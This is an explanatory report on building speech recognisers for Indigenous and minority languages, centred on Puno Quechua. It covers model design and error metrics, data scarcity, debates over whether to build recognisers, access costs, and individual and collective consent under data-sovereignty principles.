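# Speech recognition for Indigenous and minority languages: consent, scarce data, access and the cost of errors

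## What a speech recogniser needs and why most languages lack one

A speech recogniser is software that converts recorded speech into written text, a process called automatic speech recognition (ASR). Recognisers are used for dictation on phones, automatic captions, voice assistants and searches through audio archives. The first ones, in the mid-twentieth century, handled only digits or a few scripted words. Today the best come close to human accuracy in English, Mandarin and other languages with plenty of recorded data, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have no recogniser, or one too poor to rely on.

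Closing that gap for an Indigenous or minority language takes more than engineering. Speakers have to want a recogniser and agree to be recorded, someone has to settle who controls the audio afterwards, and people who can write the language have to transcribe it. The finished recogniser will also make mistakes that affect its users.

### From sound to text

Nearly every modern recogniser has an encoder, which turns sound into an internal description, and a decoder, which turns that description into letters. The input is a recording, stored as a long row of numbers, usually 16,000 for each second of speech. Much of the recent work on small languages builds on wav2vec 2.0, an encoder design from 2020. Its first layers take the row in slices of 25 milliseconds, starting a new slice every 20 milliseconds, and turn each slice into a short list of numbers, so a second of speech becomes about fifty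 lists. A Transformer, the type of neural network that also powers chatbots, then revises each list based on the lists around it.

The encoder has to learn which differences in sound distinguish words, and these vary by language. In southern Quechua, *tanta*, *t'anta* and *thanta* are separate words (roughly "gathering", "bread" and "worn out"). They differ only in how the speaker releases the first consonant. Spanish has no such contrast, so an encoder trained only on Spanish has not had to learn to separate them.

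The simplest decoder is a single layer that scores every character of the alphabet for each slice of audio. Because there are far more slices than letters, a technique called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds a blank symbol meaning "nothing new here". The program then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so that "hh-e-l-l-oo", with dashes for blanks, becomes "hello". A Transformer decoder needs more computation. It produces the text one character at a time, basing each choice on the audio and the characters already written, so it can use context to settle an unclear sound. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, built both kinds for Meta, with an inventory of 9,812 characters to cover all the scripts of their languages.

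Older speech recognisers, of a kind still common in the 2010s, used two separate models. Prud'hommeaux, Jimerson and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Supporting Endangered Language Documentation*, explain that an acoustic model links sounds to speech segments, while a language model learns from any available text to predict which words or letters tend to follow which. Adding a language model easily improves recognition for a big language, which has far more text than transcribed audio. An endangered language may have only a few thousand words of text in all.

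### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A network starts with random settings, and training adjusts them. In the straightforward method, the program runs a recording through the network, compares the output with a human transcript, changes the settings slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this millions of times. This method needs a great many transcribed hours, meaning hours of speech paired with a checked written transcript. Switchboard, a standard collection of American telephone conversations, has 2,000 transcribed hours, and Baidu reportedly trained its commercial recogniser on 40,000. Prud'hommeaux and colleagues estimate that the typical endangered language has a handful.

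Pre-training gets round part of the shortage by using speech that nobody has transcribed. The program hides random stretches of the encoder's input. For each hidden moment the network must then pick out the true content from a set that also holds 100 decoys, taken from other hidden moments of the same recording. The quantity that training pushes down is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(*c*, *q*)) / Σ exp(sim(*c*, *q̃*)) ]

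Here *c* is the encoder's output at the hidden moment and *q* is the true content. The sum runs over the true content and all the decoys, and sim measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The loss falls as *c* becomes more similar to *q* than to the decoys. It needs no transcript because the true content comes from the recording itself. With enough audio, the encoder learns to represent the general patterns of speech. Keren and colleagues pre-trained their largest encoder on 4.3 million hours of audio, which would take about 490 years to play.

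After pre-training, the encoder still has no connection between sounds and spelling. Developers add this by fine-tuning, in which they attach a decoder and continue training on transcribed speech in the target language. Fine-tuning can use a tiny amount of speech compared with pre-training. Romero, Gómez-Canaval and Torre (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition Advancements for Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, took an encoder that Meta had pre-trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages and fine-tuned it for Quechua on about 12 hours, more than a quarter of which were speeded-up or slowed-down copies of other recordings. Pre-training therefore reduces the need for transcripts but doesn't remove it, and for most languages transcripts are the hard part to obtain.

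### Counting the errors

The usual score for a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the recogniser's output with a correct human transcript, the reference, and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference

In an example from Prud'hommeaux and colleagues, the speaker says "This is a short example sentence" and the recogniser writes "Thus is an example of sentence". Two words are wrong ("thus" for "this", "an" for "a"), one is missing ("short") and one is extra ("of"). Four errors against six spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 66.7%. Because extra words count as errors, a very bad transcript can have a WER above 100%.

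The character error rate (CER) is calculated in the same way, but with characters instead of words. In the example, the two sentences differ by ten single-character changes and the reference has 32 characters, including spaces, so the CER is about 31%. The CER is normally much lower than the WER for the same transcript, so anyone comparing published figures needs to know which measure each one uses.

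Prud'hommeaux and colleagues report that the WER of recognisers on Switchboard had stalled at 20 to 25% before deep learning and had fallen to about 5% by 2021, roughly the rate of trained native transcribers on the same recordings. WER doesn't show which words were wrong or how much the errors matter, and this weakness becomes serious for languages with long words.

### Low-resource, Indigenous, minority

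People use these three labels almost interchangeably in this field, and they measure different things.

A low-resource language is one with little transcribed speech or digital text to train on, however many people speak it. The threshold varies between papers, so the label means little without the number of hours. In 2021, Prud'hommeaux and colleagues counted Haitian Creole and Bengali, the majority language of Bangladesh, as low-resource because such languages had only dozens or hundreds of transcribed hours readily available. *MoLGE* (2026), a paper on recognition across 495 languages, calls a language low-resource below 10 hours and high-resource above 50, which would make some of the 2021 examples high-resource.

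Guarani has between 6 and 10 million speakers, mainly in Paraguay and its neighbours, but little recorded speech for training a recogniser. In a 2022 competition for Indigenous languages of the Americas, Romero and colleagues had about 19 minutes of Guarani to train on, which they increased to just under an hour by adding altered copies. Another group at around the same time had more, but still only 10 hours.

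Romero and colleagues define an Indigenous language as one that evolved in a particular region and belongs to a specific community. By that broad definition, they count 6,000 of the world's 7,000 languages as Indigenous. In politics, the word usually refers to peoples who were in a region before a colonising state and who often claim the right to govern their own affairs, including recordings of their speech. An Indigenous community's everyday speech can also be a variety of a very well-resourced language, as with Australian Aboriginal English.

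Whether a language is a minority language depends on the area being considered. Quechua is a minority language in Peru as a whole, but it is still the most common first language in the country's southern highlands, especially in rural areas, according to GeoCurrents' *Language & Ethnicity in the 2026 Peruvian Presidential Election* (2026). At a rural clinic there, most patients may well speak it as their first language.

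Seneca, the language of an Iroquoian people in western New York State and nearby Ontario, is an extreme case of all three labels. Prud'hommeaux and colleagues estimate that it has roughly 50 elderly first-language speakers and 100 or more second-language speakers. Its shortage of recordings is a different problem from Guarani's, because Guarani has millions of speakers who could in principle be recorded.

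### Quechua and its speakers

Quechua is a family of related languages spoken along the Andes, from southern Colombia to north-west Argentina. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of native speakers at about 7 million, including 3,805,531 counted in Peru's 2017 census. The two main catalogues of the world's languages list 43 and 44 varieties, in two broad branches, while Peru's government uses only four groupings.

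Speakers of one Quechua variety may not understand another, which matters to anyone building a recogniser. Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues (2026), in *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, complain that earlier projects often pooled recordings under the single label "Quechua", sometimes without identifying the variety at all. A recogniser trained on such a pool may not suit speakers of any one variety. But if the family is split into forty datasets, each one starts out much smaller.

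Puno Quechua, spoken around Lake Titicaca in southern Peru, is the variety with the best-documented recent work. A little under half a million people spoke it in 2017, though two papers that cite that year's census give slightly different counts. The 2025 paper gives 474,203, first as the number of Quechua speakers in the Puno region and then as the number of Puno Quechua speakers. Those two numbers need not be the same, since people move and neighbouring varieties overlap. The 2026 paper estimates about 465,000.

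Quechua speakers fell from 87.23% of the region's population in 1940 to 50% in 1993 and 38.01% in 2007. Results of the 2025 census, as given in Panamericana Televisión's *Censo Nacional 2025* (2026) and Andina's *Nearly 9 million Peruvians identify as Indigenous or Afro-Peruvian* (2026), imply that about 5.1 million Peruvians identify as Quechua, well above the 3.8 million who spoke it in 2017. Tosso's *Censo 2025 registra menor autoidentificación indígena* (2026) reports that fewer people identified as Quechua in 2025 than in 2017, though Indigenous organisations dispute parts of how the state ran the census. This fall is weak evidence about the number of speakers, because many people evidently identify as Quechua without speaking the language.

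Quechua builds words by adding suffixes to a root, so one word can express what takes a phrase in English. *Wasiykunapi*, "in my houses", is *wasi* (house) plus endings for "my", plural and "in". If a recogniser gets only the last letter wrong, it has made one character error in eleven, but the whole word counts as an error in the word error rate (WER). Suffixes also produce many distinct word forms, most of them rare in any small collection of text.

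The other feature is schooling, which in Puno is almost entirely in Spanish. Huaman and colleagues describe speakers of Puno Quechua as largely illiterate in their own language, and give this as their main reason for building a recogniser. People who speak Quechua but do not write it cannot use any service that requires typed text, and speech input would give them access. This is a good argument for speech input, but low literacy also makes the recogniser harder to produce, because few speakers can write the transcripts needed to train it and even fewer can check its output.

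### Why most languages were left out, and how coverage grew

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. A project for a small language usually has to start from nothing. The team must find speakers, settle on a spelling, record in places with poor equipment and bad roads, and transcribe the recordings, all for a small dataset. Keren and colleagues add that researchers win recognition by improving scores on well-known benchmarks, which a recogniser for Kotiria (about 2,000 speakers in the north-west Amazon) will never do. Some researchers also stay away out of ethical concern that an outside institution would take a community's language data and return little.

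A recogniser outputs text, so the language also needs a writing system that its speakers use and understand. Keren and colleagues excluded languages without one, and they note that one reference database on the world's scripts lacks enough information to classify 2,586 languages. Many of those may well be written, but people building a recogniser cannot assume so.

Keren and colleagues respond to the ethical hesitation by arguing that the decision to leave a language out also harms people. Recorded folktales and speeches stay unsearchable, speakers go without dictation and subtitles, and young people may switch to whichever language their phones support. Meta has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the first two harms are real wherever speakers want those uses. The third is more conjecture than finding, since young people have many other reasons to change languages.

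For a long time, each speech recogniser covered only a few languages. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, supports 99, according to VentureBeat. In 2023 Google pre-trained its Universal Speech Model on 12 million hours of speech in more than 300 languages, and Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) passed 1,100 languages. MMS relied largely on recordings of people reading religious texts, which exist for many languages that have almost no other recordings. These recordings are limited to a few speakers per language, reading aloud on one subject.

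Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier recogniser had supported. Meta paid for new recordings in several hundred languages, aiming for 10 hours from 10 speakers in each. One version can also transcribe other languages without further training if the user supplies a few recordings and their transcripts at the time of use. According to VentureBeat, this could extend coverage to more than 5,400 languages. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that this method is less accurate than a fully trained recogniser.

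A year later no system appears to cover more languages. Meta's next large release in the series, *Omnilingual MT* (2026), translates text between 1,600 languages, and its developers propose translating speech by feeding it the recogniser's output. Commercial products cover far fewer languages, because companies sell recognisers where they expect customers. Cohere (2026) built its recogniser for 14 "enterprise-critical languages". Meta's own transcription product of September 2026 handles just over 70 (Stasimioti, 2026, *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription*), and Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), announced on 3 December, handles 65. The models with much wider coverage are research models that someone has to download, test and usually adapt.

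Even when a recogniser is listed as supporting a language, its transcripts may not be usable. Meta's page for the *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library* gives a CER below 10% for 78% of the 1,600 languages, which leaves more than 350 at 10% or higher. On spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, *WaxalNet* (2026) found that the best ready-made recogniser covering all of them, the largest Omnilingual model, had an average WER of 52.3%, or about one error for every two words spoken. Accuracy also varies widely between systems. For te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, *BuzzASR* (2026) measured WERs from 7.82% with that same Omnilingual model to 74.62% with Cohere's. A recogniser given a language outside its training may still produce text, which can make the failure harder to notice. In tests reported in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), one of Google's Gemma 4 models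 transcribed Finnish as Arabic or Spanish.

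## Deciding what the recogniser is for and who will be able to use it

A team has to decide what its recogniser is for before it records anyone, because the purpose determines how many errors users can tolerate, what kind of speech the team needs and whose consent it has to get. An error rate that would ruin subtitles may be good enough for finding a folktale in an archive. The purpose also determines who can use the recogniser, since a dictation tool does not help someone who cannot read its output.

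### Six uses and the errors each can tolerate

There is no standard word error rate (WER) below which a recogniser counts as good enough for a given job. Whether a recogniser is good enough depends more on which words the user needs and whether somebody who knows the language checks the output.

Searching an archive tolerates the most errors. Someone looking for every interview that mentions a particular flood needs the recogniser to get the word right only once per recording. If it gets 35% of words wrong and the errors fall at random, a word spoken four times comes out right at least once in 98.5% of recordings (1 − 0.35⁴). But real errors aren't random. A place name missing from the training data will probably come out wrong every time, and people often search for names.

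For searching, the character error rate (CER) can be more informative than the WER. Huaman and colleagues ran Meta's older MMS recogniser, set to the neighbouring Cusco variety, on read sentences in Puno Quechua. It got 35% of the words wrong but only 5.3% of the characters, so most of the wrong words were probably off by a letter or so. A search program that accepts near matches could still find many of them. But interviews are harder to recognise than read sentences. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026), based on interviews with elders in New Zealand who speak English and Cantonese, stresses how limited recognisers are on real recordings of this kind.

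Errors also do fairly little harm when the recogniser helps with transcription, because a fluent speaker corrects every line. Transcribing one hour of audio by hand can take up to 40 hours, according to SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026), so saving even a little time would be welcome. But correcting the draft has to be quicker than transcribing by hand. For Ikema Miyakoan, an endangered language of Okinawa in Japan, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (2026) reports a CER of 14.8%, or about one wrong character in seven, after training on a 6.33-hour collection. Steven Bird pointed out in *Sparse Transcription* (2020) that nobody had yet shown that correcting the output of systems with similar error rates saved time.

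Dictation needs to work better than typing. The best small recogniser that Huaman and colleagues trained got 3.15% of words wrong on spontaneous answers similar to its training material, and 27.4% wrong on clips from radio and social media. In a 20-word message, the first rate would produce less than one error on average, and the second five or six. Users also need to read Quechua to spot the errors, and most speakers in Puno cannot read it. Dictation would mainly help people who already write the language, such as teachers and journalists.

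Huaman and colleagues give low literacy as their reason for building a recogniser, but it is more specifically a reason to build voice services, where a person speaks and the computer acts or answers aloud. These are hard to do well because the caller never sees a transcript. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a telephone agent that fills in benefit forms for people in rural India, many of whom cannot read. The questions depend on earlier answers, so one misheard answer can lead to the wrong questions for the rest of the call. If the recogniser captures each answer correctly 95% of the time, 60% of ten-question calls finish without a mistake. At 99%, 90% do. Reading each answer back to the caller would catch some of the errors.

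A service that accepts only a few answers can use a weaker recogniser, because telling "yes" from "no" is much easier than transcribing free speech. A keypad may be enough, with no recogniser at all. Callers to early telephone services preferred pressing keys to using poor speech recognition, according to *FormBharo*. But it also cites a 2009 experiment in which a carefully designed speech interface led to higher completion rates than a keypad, both for people who could read and for people who could not. A voice service also has to reply, so a Quechua one would need synthetic Quechua speech or a stock of recorded replies.

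An editor can correct the subtitles of a recorded programme before anyone sees them, but not those of a live one. Deaf viewers cannot check the subtitles against the sound, as hearing viewers can. Quechua subtitles would suit learners and the few people who read the language. Spanish subtitles would reach more people in Puno, but the recognised text would have to be translated, which adds more errors.

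A good recogniser overlooks small differences in pronunciation so that it can produce the intended word, but a tool for teaching pronunciation has to catch them. If a learner asking for bread says *tanta* (gathering) instead of *t'anta*, a recogniser that uses the context to write *t'anta* hides the mistake. For teaching, a more useful test than WER is how often the recogniser can tell such pairs apart when the context gives no help.

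| Use | Who gains most | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Searching an archive | Families, teachers and researchers | The people in the recordings or their relatives, and whoever holds the archive |
| Help with transcription | Transcribers and linguists | The transcribers, and the community on how to spell |
| Dictation | People who already write the language | Writers and teachers, especially on spelling |
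| Voice services | Speakers who do not read the language | The intended callers, and the clinic or office that acts on their answers |
| Subtitles | Learners, and deaf viewers who read the language | The broadcaster and the people on screen |
| Pronunciation teaching | Learners with no fluent speaker nearby | Teachers, and the elders whose speech becomes the model |

A recogniser's output has to follow a particular spelling system, so someone has to choose one. The Ikema developers warn that a recogniser for a traditionally unwritten language may favour a writing system that the community doesn't widely support. In south-west Australia, one people's name has at least three spellings in use (Nyungar, Noongar and Nyoongar), and the choice between them belongs to that people.

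### The argument over whether to build

Keren and colleagues argue that not building a recogniser for a neglected language "is itself a decision" that deepens existing inequalities. In response to fears of exploitation, they favour working with communities and paying speakers over staying away. They also argue that even a modest recogniser can transform a community's access to its own oral archives. They publish their models and let users add a language with a few examples, hoping that speakers can then make further decisions themselves.

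This case also comes from outside large companies. Michael Running Wolf, an Indigenous scientist who leads First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR) with Caroline Running Wolf, told SFU News that Indigenous languages will have little space left as AI becomes more important to everyday life. FLAIR works with the Gwich'in, Kwakwaka'wakw and Makah in North America and the Yawanawá in Brazil. Community members and language experts first develop a curriculum, then the community compiles recordings with matching text, and the team trains its models only after that.

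Steven Bird, the best-known critic of building speech technology by default, spent some thirty years developing technology for endangered languages before concluding that much of it had the wrong starting point. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) says that after 25 years there is scant evidence that recording and archiving languages has played a significant part in saving them, and that nobody systematically tests whether speech technology improves a language's chances. Languages survive when children learn them, and a recogniser doesn't obviously help with that. Bird quotes Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, who told a government meeting in Australia that "you don't revive a language with an app".

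Bird also makes the more practical objection that if a tool only lets people do in their own language what they already do comfortably in the dominant one, they will tend to slip back to the dominant one. He would first ask what people are already motivated to do, and then whether technology could help them do more of it. When he asked two friends in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, about their hopes for their language, they talked about knowledge and children.

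Bird (2024), in *Must NLP be Extractive?*, divides the world's languages into about 500 that have institutions behind them, with schooling and a standard spelling, and some 6,500 that people mainly speak rather than write. He argues that speakers of these 6,500 use another language, which he calls a contact language, for business with outsiders. They don't look up information in their own language, because they can ask an elder. He concludes that speech recognition should concentrate on contact languages in all their local forms. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, also objected to ranking every language on a single scale from poor to rich in data.

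His example of a different approach comes from Kabulwarnamyo, an Arnhem Land settlement of about 50 people. Bird walked one route with each of eight residents, who explained the same 18 places along it to him in Kunwinjku, the local language. He planned to put the recordings, about 1 hour 40 minutes in all, on newcomers' phones so that they could listen as they walked the route. Listeners needed no transcript, though Bird made one for his own records. Many of the guides liked not having to write, because a new spelling standard had made people afraid of getting words wrong. The project is good evidence that recorded speech can be valuable without a recogniser, but weak evidence that larger communities don't want one, since it involved eight guides in one settlement where Bird had lived and worked for years.

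Australian Aboriginal English shows what his advice on contact languages might look like in practice. Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025) report in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* that most Indigenous people in Australia speak it, and that ordinary English recognisers serve it poorly. They argue that people should be able to use whichever of their varieties they prefer, and that technologists should care as much about how Indigenous people speak now as about ancestral languages. One of the four authors works for Google, which has a commercial interest in better English recognition, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

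Bird and the Omnilingual team agree on more than their wording suggests. Both want to work with communities, and Bird says it would be counterproductive for researchers to drop Indigenous languages altogether. One difference is the order in which they would do the work. Omnilingual covers 1,600 languages, and no team could have spent years with each community first, so most of them got a recogniser before anyone had asked what it was for. Bird thinks this is backwards, however openly the developers release the result. But if researchers follow his approach, communities that would have welcomed a recogniser may wait a long time for a researcher to arrive.

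They also disagree about whether people have any use for typing, searching or giving commands in their own language. The answer varies, and Puno doesn't fit Bird's division well. Quechua there has a written standard and appears on radio and social media, but schooling is in Spanish and few speakers write Quechua. Bird's advice would favour a recogniser for Spanish as Quechua speakers pronounce it. That would help people who are comfortable in both languages but leave out those with little Spanish, whom a Quechua voice service would help most. So a team in Puno needs to know how many people speak little Spanish and what they need to do by phone.

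### Transcribing only the words someone needs

For collections of recordings, Bird proposes something between a full transcript and none, which he calls sparse transcription. He thinks linguists and engineers create much of their own backlog by insisting on transcribing every sound, transcribing everything, and doing so before translation. His alternative works roughly like this:

1. A speaker and a linguist compile a list of words with their meanings, and record someone saying each one.
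2. Software divides the recordings at pauses for breath. Speakers explain each passage in a more widely spoken language, which is quicker than writing it out.
3. The software looks for places where a listed word seems to occur, and gives each guess a confidence score. A person confirms or rejects the guesses, perhaps by swiping on a phone, and the confirmed ones improve the next search.
4. Someone transcribes in full only the passages that turn out to matter, adding new words to the list along the way.

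WER makes little sense for a partial transcript, so Bird would judge the word-finding step by precision and recall:

precision = correct guesses / all guesses

recall = correct guesses / all the times the word really occurs

Suppose people say *unu* (water) 50 times in a collection of recordings. If the software marks 40 places as *unu* and 30 of them are right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. A researcher who wants every mention of a water dispute needs high recall and can tolerate false alarms, while a teacher looking for three good examples needs only high precision.

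The method suits Quechua in one respect, because the list can hold roots and suffixes separately. A search for *wasi* (house) can then find the word whatever endings follow. People who have never written Quechua can also help, because they can still say whether a clip contains a word.

But *Sparse Transcription* proposes a design and reports no trial of it. Bird leaves open how the software should find the words and what the screen should look like, and he gives a "qualified yes" to the question of whether the method removes the transcription backlog. The method produces an index, so it can support archive search and perhaps simple spoken commands, but not dictation or subtitles. Pre-trained models have also made full recognisers much easier to build since 2020. I expect a full recogniser to be the better choice, even for search, for a language that already has a dozen or more transcribed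 hours, but sparse transcription still looks sensible for one that has an hour or two.

### What speakers say they want

Surveys could settle part of this argument, but the existing ones mostly reach people who are easy to survey. The largest recent one is from Indonesia, which has more than 700 languages. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) reports 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 of them. Respondents rated six technologies from "not important" (0) to "very important" (3), and the researchers divided the average by 3 to get a score between 0 and 1. Searching for information scored 0.860 and translation 0.771. Speech-to-text came fifth with 0.678, which corresponds to an average answer of "important".

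The 196 speakers of threatened languages rated speech-to-text about 8% higher than the full sample. The 17 speakers of languages close to extinction rated it 28% lower. That would fit Bird's view that such communities have other priorities, but 17 people are too few to rely on. The 188 people unfamiliar with speech-to-text rated it 17% lower than average. Perhaps people see its use only after trying it, or perhaps those who had no use for it never tried it.

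A bigger problem is that the researchers recruited respondents by sending an online form through their professional networks. About five in six had been to university, and nearly all used a phone or computer regularly. People who cannot read, who have the most to gain from speaking to a machine, could hardly have taken part.

Other surveys give different rankings. In the online survey of German dialect speakers in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), the 327 respondents ranked digital assistants that understand dialect above translation and spelling checkers, whereas Indonesian respondents ranked digital assistants last. Lent and colleagues interviewed 37 people in Creole-speaking communities, as well as experts, and identified speech transcription as a critical unmet need. A team therefore can't apply one community's ranking to another.

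Evidence from the Americas is much thinner. *NLP Progress in Indigenous Latin American Languages* (2024) reports 27 responses from people its team approached. It also used a commercial survey platform to reach Indigenous-language speakers and the general public. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders and included Quechua among its languages, but it was about translation. Meta interviewed speakers of small languages for its translation project, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), and acknowledged that the immigrants it spoke to might not represent people back home.

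In Puno, the closest thing to evidence of demand for a recogniser is turnout for the campaign that Huaman and colleagues ran in January and February 2026. Of the 396 people who registered as volunteers, 151 contributed and 31 completed the whole programme. This shows that people were willing to help the language, with certificates and vouchers as a modest incentive, but not that they want to use a recogniser or what they would use it for. The team says it assessed the community's needs beforehand but does not report the results.

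Asking people directly whether they would like a speech recogniser could produce a lot of polite agreement. Hutchinson and colleagues note that direct questions can feel awkward or offensive in Aboriginal communities, and that people sometimes answer "yes" to outsiders without fully understanding the question. Their project uses yarning, an Indigenous practice of group storytelling and conversation. Elsewhere, a team could ask people to describe the last time they needed help with a form or a phone, and consider whether speech recognition would have made any difference.

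### Phones, fees and the varieties left out

In Puno, Huaman and colleagues found that expensive internet access and limited digital literacy kept people from contributing recordings. Anyone trying to use the finished recogniser would face the same obstacles. Huaman and colleagues give no figures for coverage or phone ownership, which vary greatly between a regional capital and a herding community, so a project has to collect its own figures for the places it plans to serve.

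A recogniser can run on a distant server that users reach through an app. Uncompressed speech takes up about 1.9 megabytes a minute (16,000 samples a second at two bytes each), and compression can cut that to roughly a tenth. A short question therefore costs little to send, but uploading hours of interviews on a prepaid phone can be expensive, and the app doesn't work where there is no signal.

An ordinary telephone line needs no data plan and works with the cheapest handset, but someone has to pay for the calls. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that the farming services it covers most often combine a phone line for people with basic phones and WhatsApp or an app for those with smartphones. Standard phone lines cut off the higher frequencies of speech, which may blur the difference between consonants such as *t* and *t'*, so a recogniser for phone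 calls needs testing on phone calls.

Running the recogniser on the user's device avoids data charges, but it drains the battery and restricts the choice of model, since some of the more accurate ones need far more memory than a phone has. Households that have to travel or pay to charge a phone would save on data but need to charge more often. A computer in a school or radio station could serve several people, but they would have to travel to it.

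The interface also affects who can use a speech tool. *ELR-1000* (2025) describes a recording app for rural workers in India, some of whom were using a smartphone for the first time. The app relied on icons and spoken instructions, let people check their entries before submitting them, and stored everything until the phone next had a connection. By contrast, much of Common Voice, the Mozilla website where volunteers record and check speech, was not available in Puno Quechua. Huaman and colleagues reported in 2025 that volunteers had translated 466 of its 1,793 pieces of interface text into the language, which was enough to start recording but left most of the site in other languages.

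A recogniser still costs money after the grant runs out. Commercial recognisers usually charge by the amount of audio, and a fee that is small for a ministry may be too much for a village school. In *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026), Krystal Tsosie, a Diné (Navajo) geneticist, describes a similar pattern in health research, where companies use data from Indigenous communities and then sell products that those communities can't afford. Tools that run locally avoid a continuing fee, but somebody still has to maintain them.

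Choosing a variety also excludes speakers of other varieties. In 2025, Common Voice had 17 of the more than 40 Quechua varieties. Southern Pastaza Quechua had 16 hours of recordings and Chimborazo Highland Quichua had none. Even common words differ between varieties. "A lot" is *ashkha* in Puno, and the training data for a Puno recogniser may not include the word used in neighbouring varieties. Speakers can also be excluded within a single named variety. Aboriginal English ranges from forms close to standard Australian English to forms that most speakers of standard English can't understand, and a recogniser could do well on average while failing speakers of the forms furthest from the standard.

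In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) call such choices linguistic policies, even when nobody intended them as policy. Their examples include a menu of supported languages, a system that falls back to English when it doesn't recognise a variety, and online data collection that misses rural speakers. The term is useful because it implies that somebody is responsible for the choice. A service for Puno should state which varieties its developers have tested, and it should pass callers who speak other varieties to a person instead of guessing in Spanish.

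### Questions to answer before recording starts

Hutchinson and colleagues draw four questions from earlier work with Indigenous communities. They concern the history of the place, the relationships that will last beyond the project, who controls it, and whether the technology suits the community. For a recogniser, a team should be able to write down answers to these more specific ones:

1. Who asked for it, and what do they want to do that they can't do now? In the project behind *Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), which concerns a language of Vancouver Island, a recogniser was not an original goal. A researcher with the right expertise realised that the team had the pieces to make one. That is a perfectly good way to get an idea, but the community still has to say whether it wants the result.
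2. In which language and variety would people do this task?
3. Would a keypad menu, a shared folder of recordings or a searchable word list do the job?
4. Who will notice when the recogniser is wrong, and what happens if nobody does?
5. What phones, signal and electricity do the intended users have, and who pays in three years' time?
6. Who can refuse on the speakers' behalf, and who will control the recordings?
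7. What result would make the team stop?

It is easiest to judge honestly whether a recogniser is worth building before anyone has spent the money. One cheap test is to have a fluent speaker do the recogniser's job, listening to requests and typing or acting on them. If people try this for a month and don't come back, software that makes more mistakes is unlikely to win them over. A team should also stop if the people it consults would rather spend the money on teachers, or if those entitled to refuse the project do so. It should try existing recognisers first, because if one already works well enough on the community's own speech, there may be no need to record anybody.

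## Obtaining consent and settling who controls the recordings

Once a community decides it wants a speech recogniser, someone has to ask people for recordings of their speech. Suppose a Quechua-speaking farmer signs a consent form and talks for an hour about water. He names two neighbours who fell out over an irrigation channel, recites a prayer his village says at the channel's yearly cleaning, and tells a story from his grandmother. His signature covers his own voice, but it is much less clear whether it covers what he says about the neighbours, the prayer or the story. Anyone who obtains the recording gets all of this material.

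### Individual and collective consent

Research ethics usually relies on individual consent, in which a person hears what the project is for and what could go wrong, then agrees or refuses. With collective consent, the community also decides as a body, through an assembly, a tribal council or a meeting of elders. The community's agreement doesn't oblige any member to take part, so a project that needs collective consent still has to ask each speaker.

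One reason to ask the group for consent is that recordings can contain information about people other than the speaker. Many Māori consider genealogy sacred, as Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, and people who recite their own ancestors also recite their cousins' ancestors. Kukutai, a founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, also points out that large technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups. Individual privacy rights do little to prevent this.

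A speech recogniser trained on recordings of 150 volunteers will work, more or less, on everyone else who speaks the same variety, including people who refused to take part. Refusing keeps their own recordings out of the training data, but the software can still recognise their speech.

Collective consent has drawbacks too. Leaders may ignore women, young people or those who have moved to the city, and a veto can stop an adult who is willing to read sentences aloud. It is also hard to say who could hold a veto over a whole language. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, writes that te reo does not belong to any one person or tribe, or to Māori as a whole.

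A sensible compromise is to match the type of consent to what is being recorded. Newly written sentences about buses and potatoes reveal little except the reader's voice, so the reader's own consent may be enough once the community has accepted the project. Recording a prayer or a healer's knowledge needs the agreement of whoever looks after it. In an opinion piece in the magazine of the United Nations (2026), Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park argue that people should share some knowledge only under community rules and leave other knowledge undigitised.

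### Article 31, CARE and OCAP

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right "to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage", including oral traditions and literatures. They have the same right over their intellectual property in this heritage. The article also calls on states to work with Indigenous peoples on effective measures to protect these rights.

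Article 31 doesn't mention data or contain the phrase "free, prior and informed consent", which appears in other articles and means agreement without pressure, before the work starts, from people who understand it. The Declaration isn't a treaty, so a community can't normally take a company to court for breaching it. Enforcement depends on national law, which often doesn't provide it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy.

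Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about them, their languages and their knowledge. Two sets of principles make the claim more specific. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the data.
- Authority to control: they should have the power to govern it.
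- Responsibility: people who work with the data should show how their work supports Indigenous self-determination.
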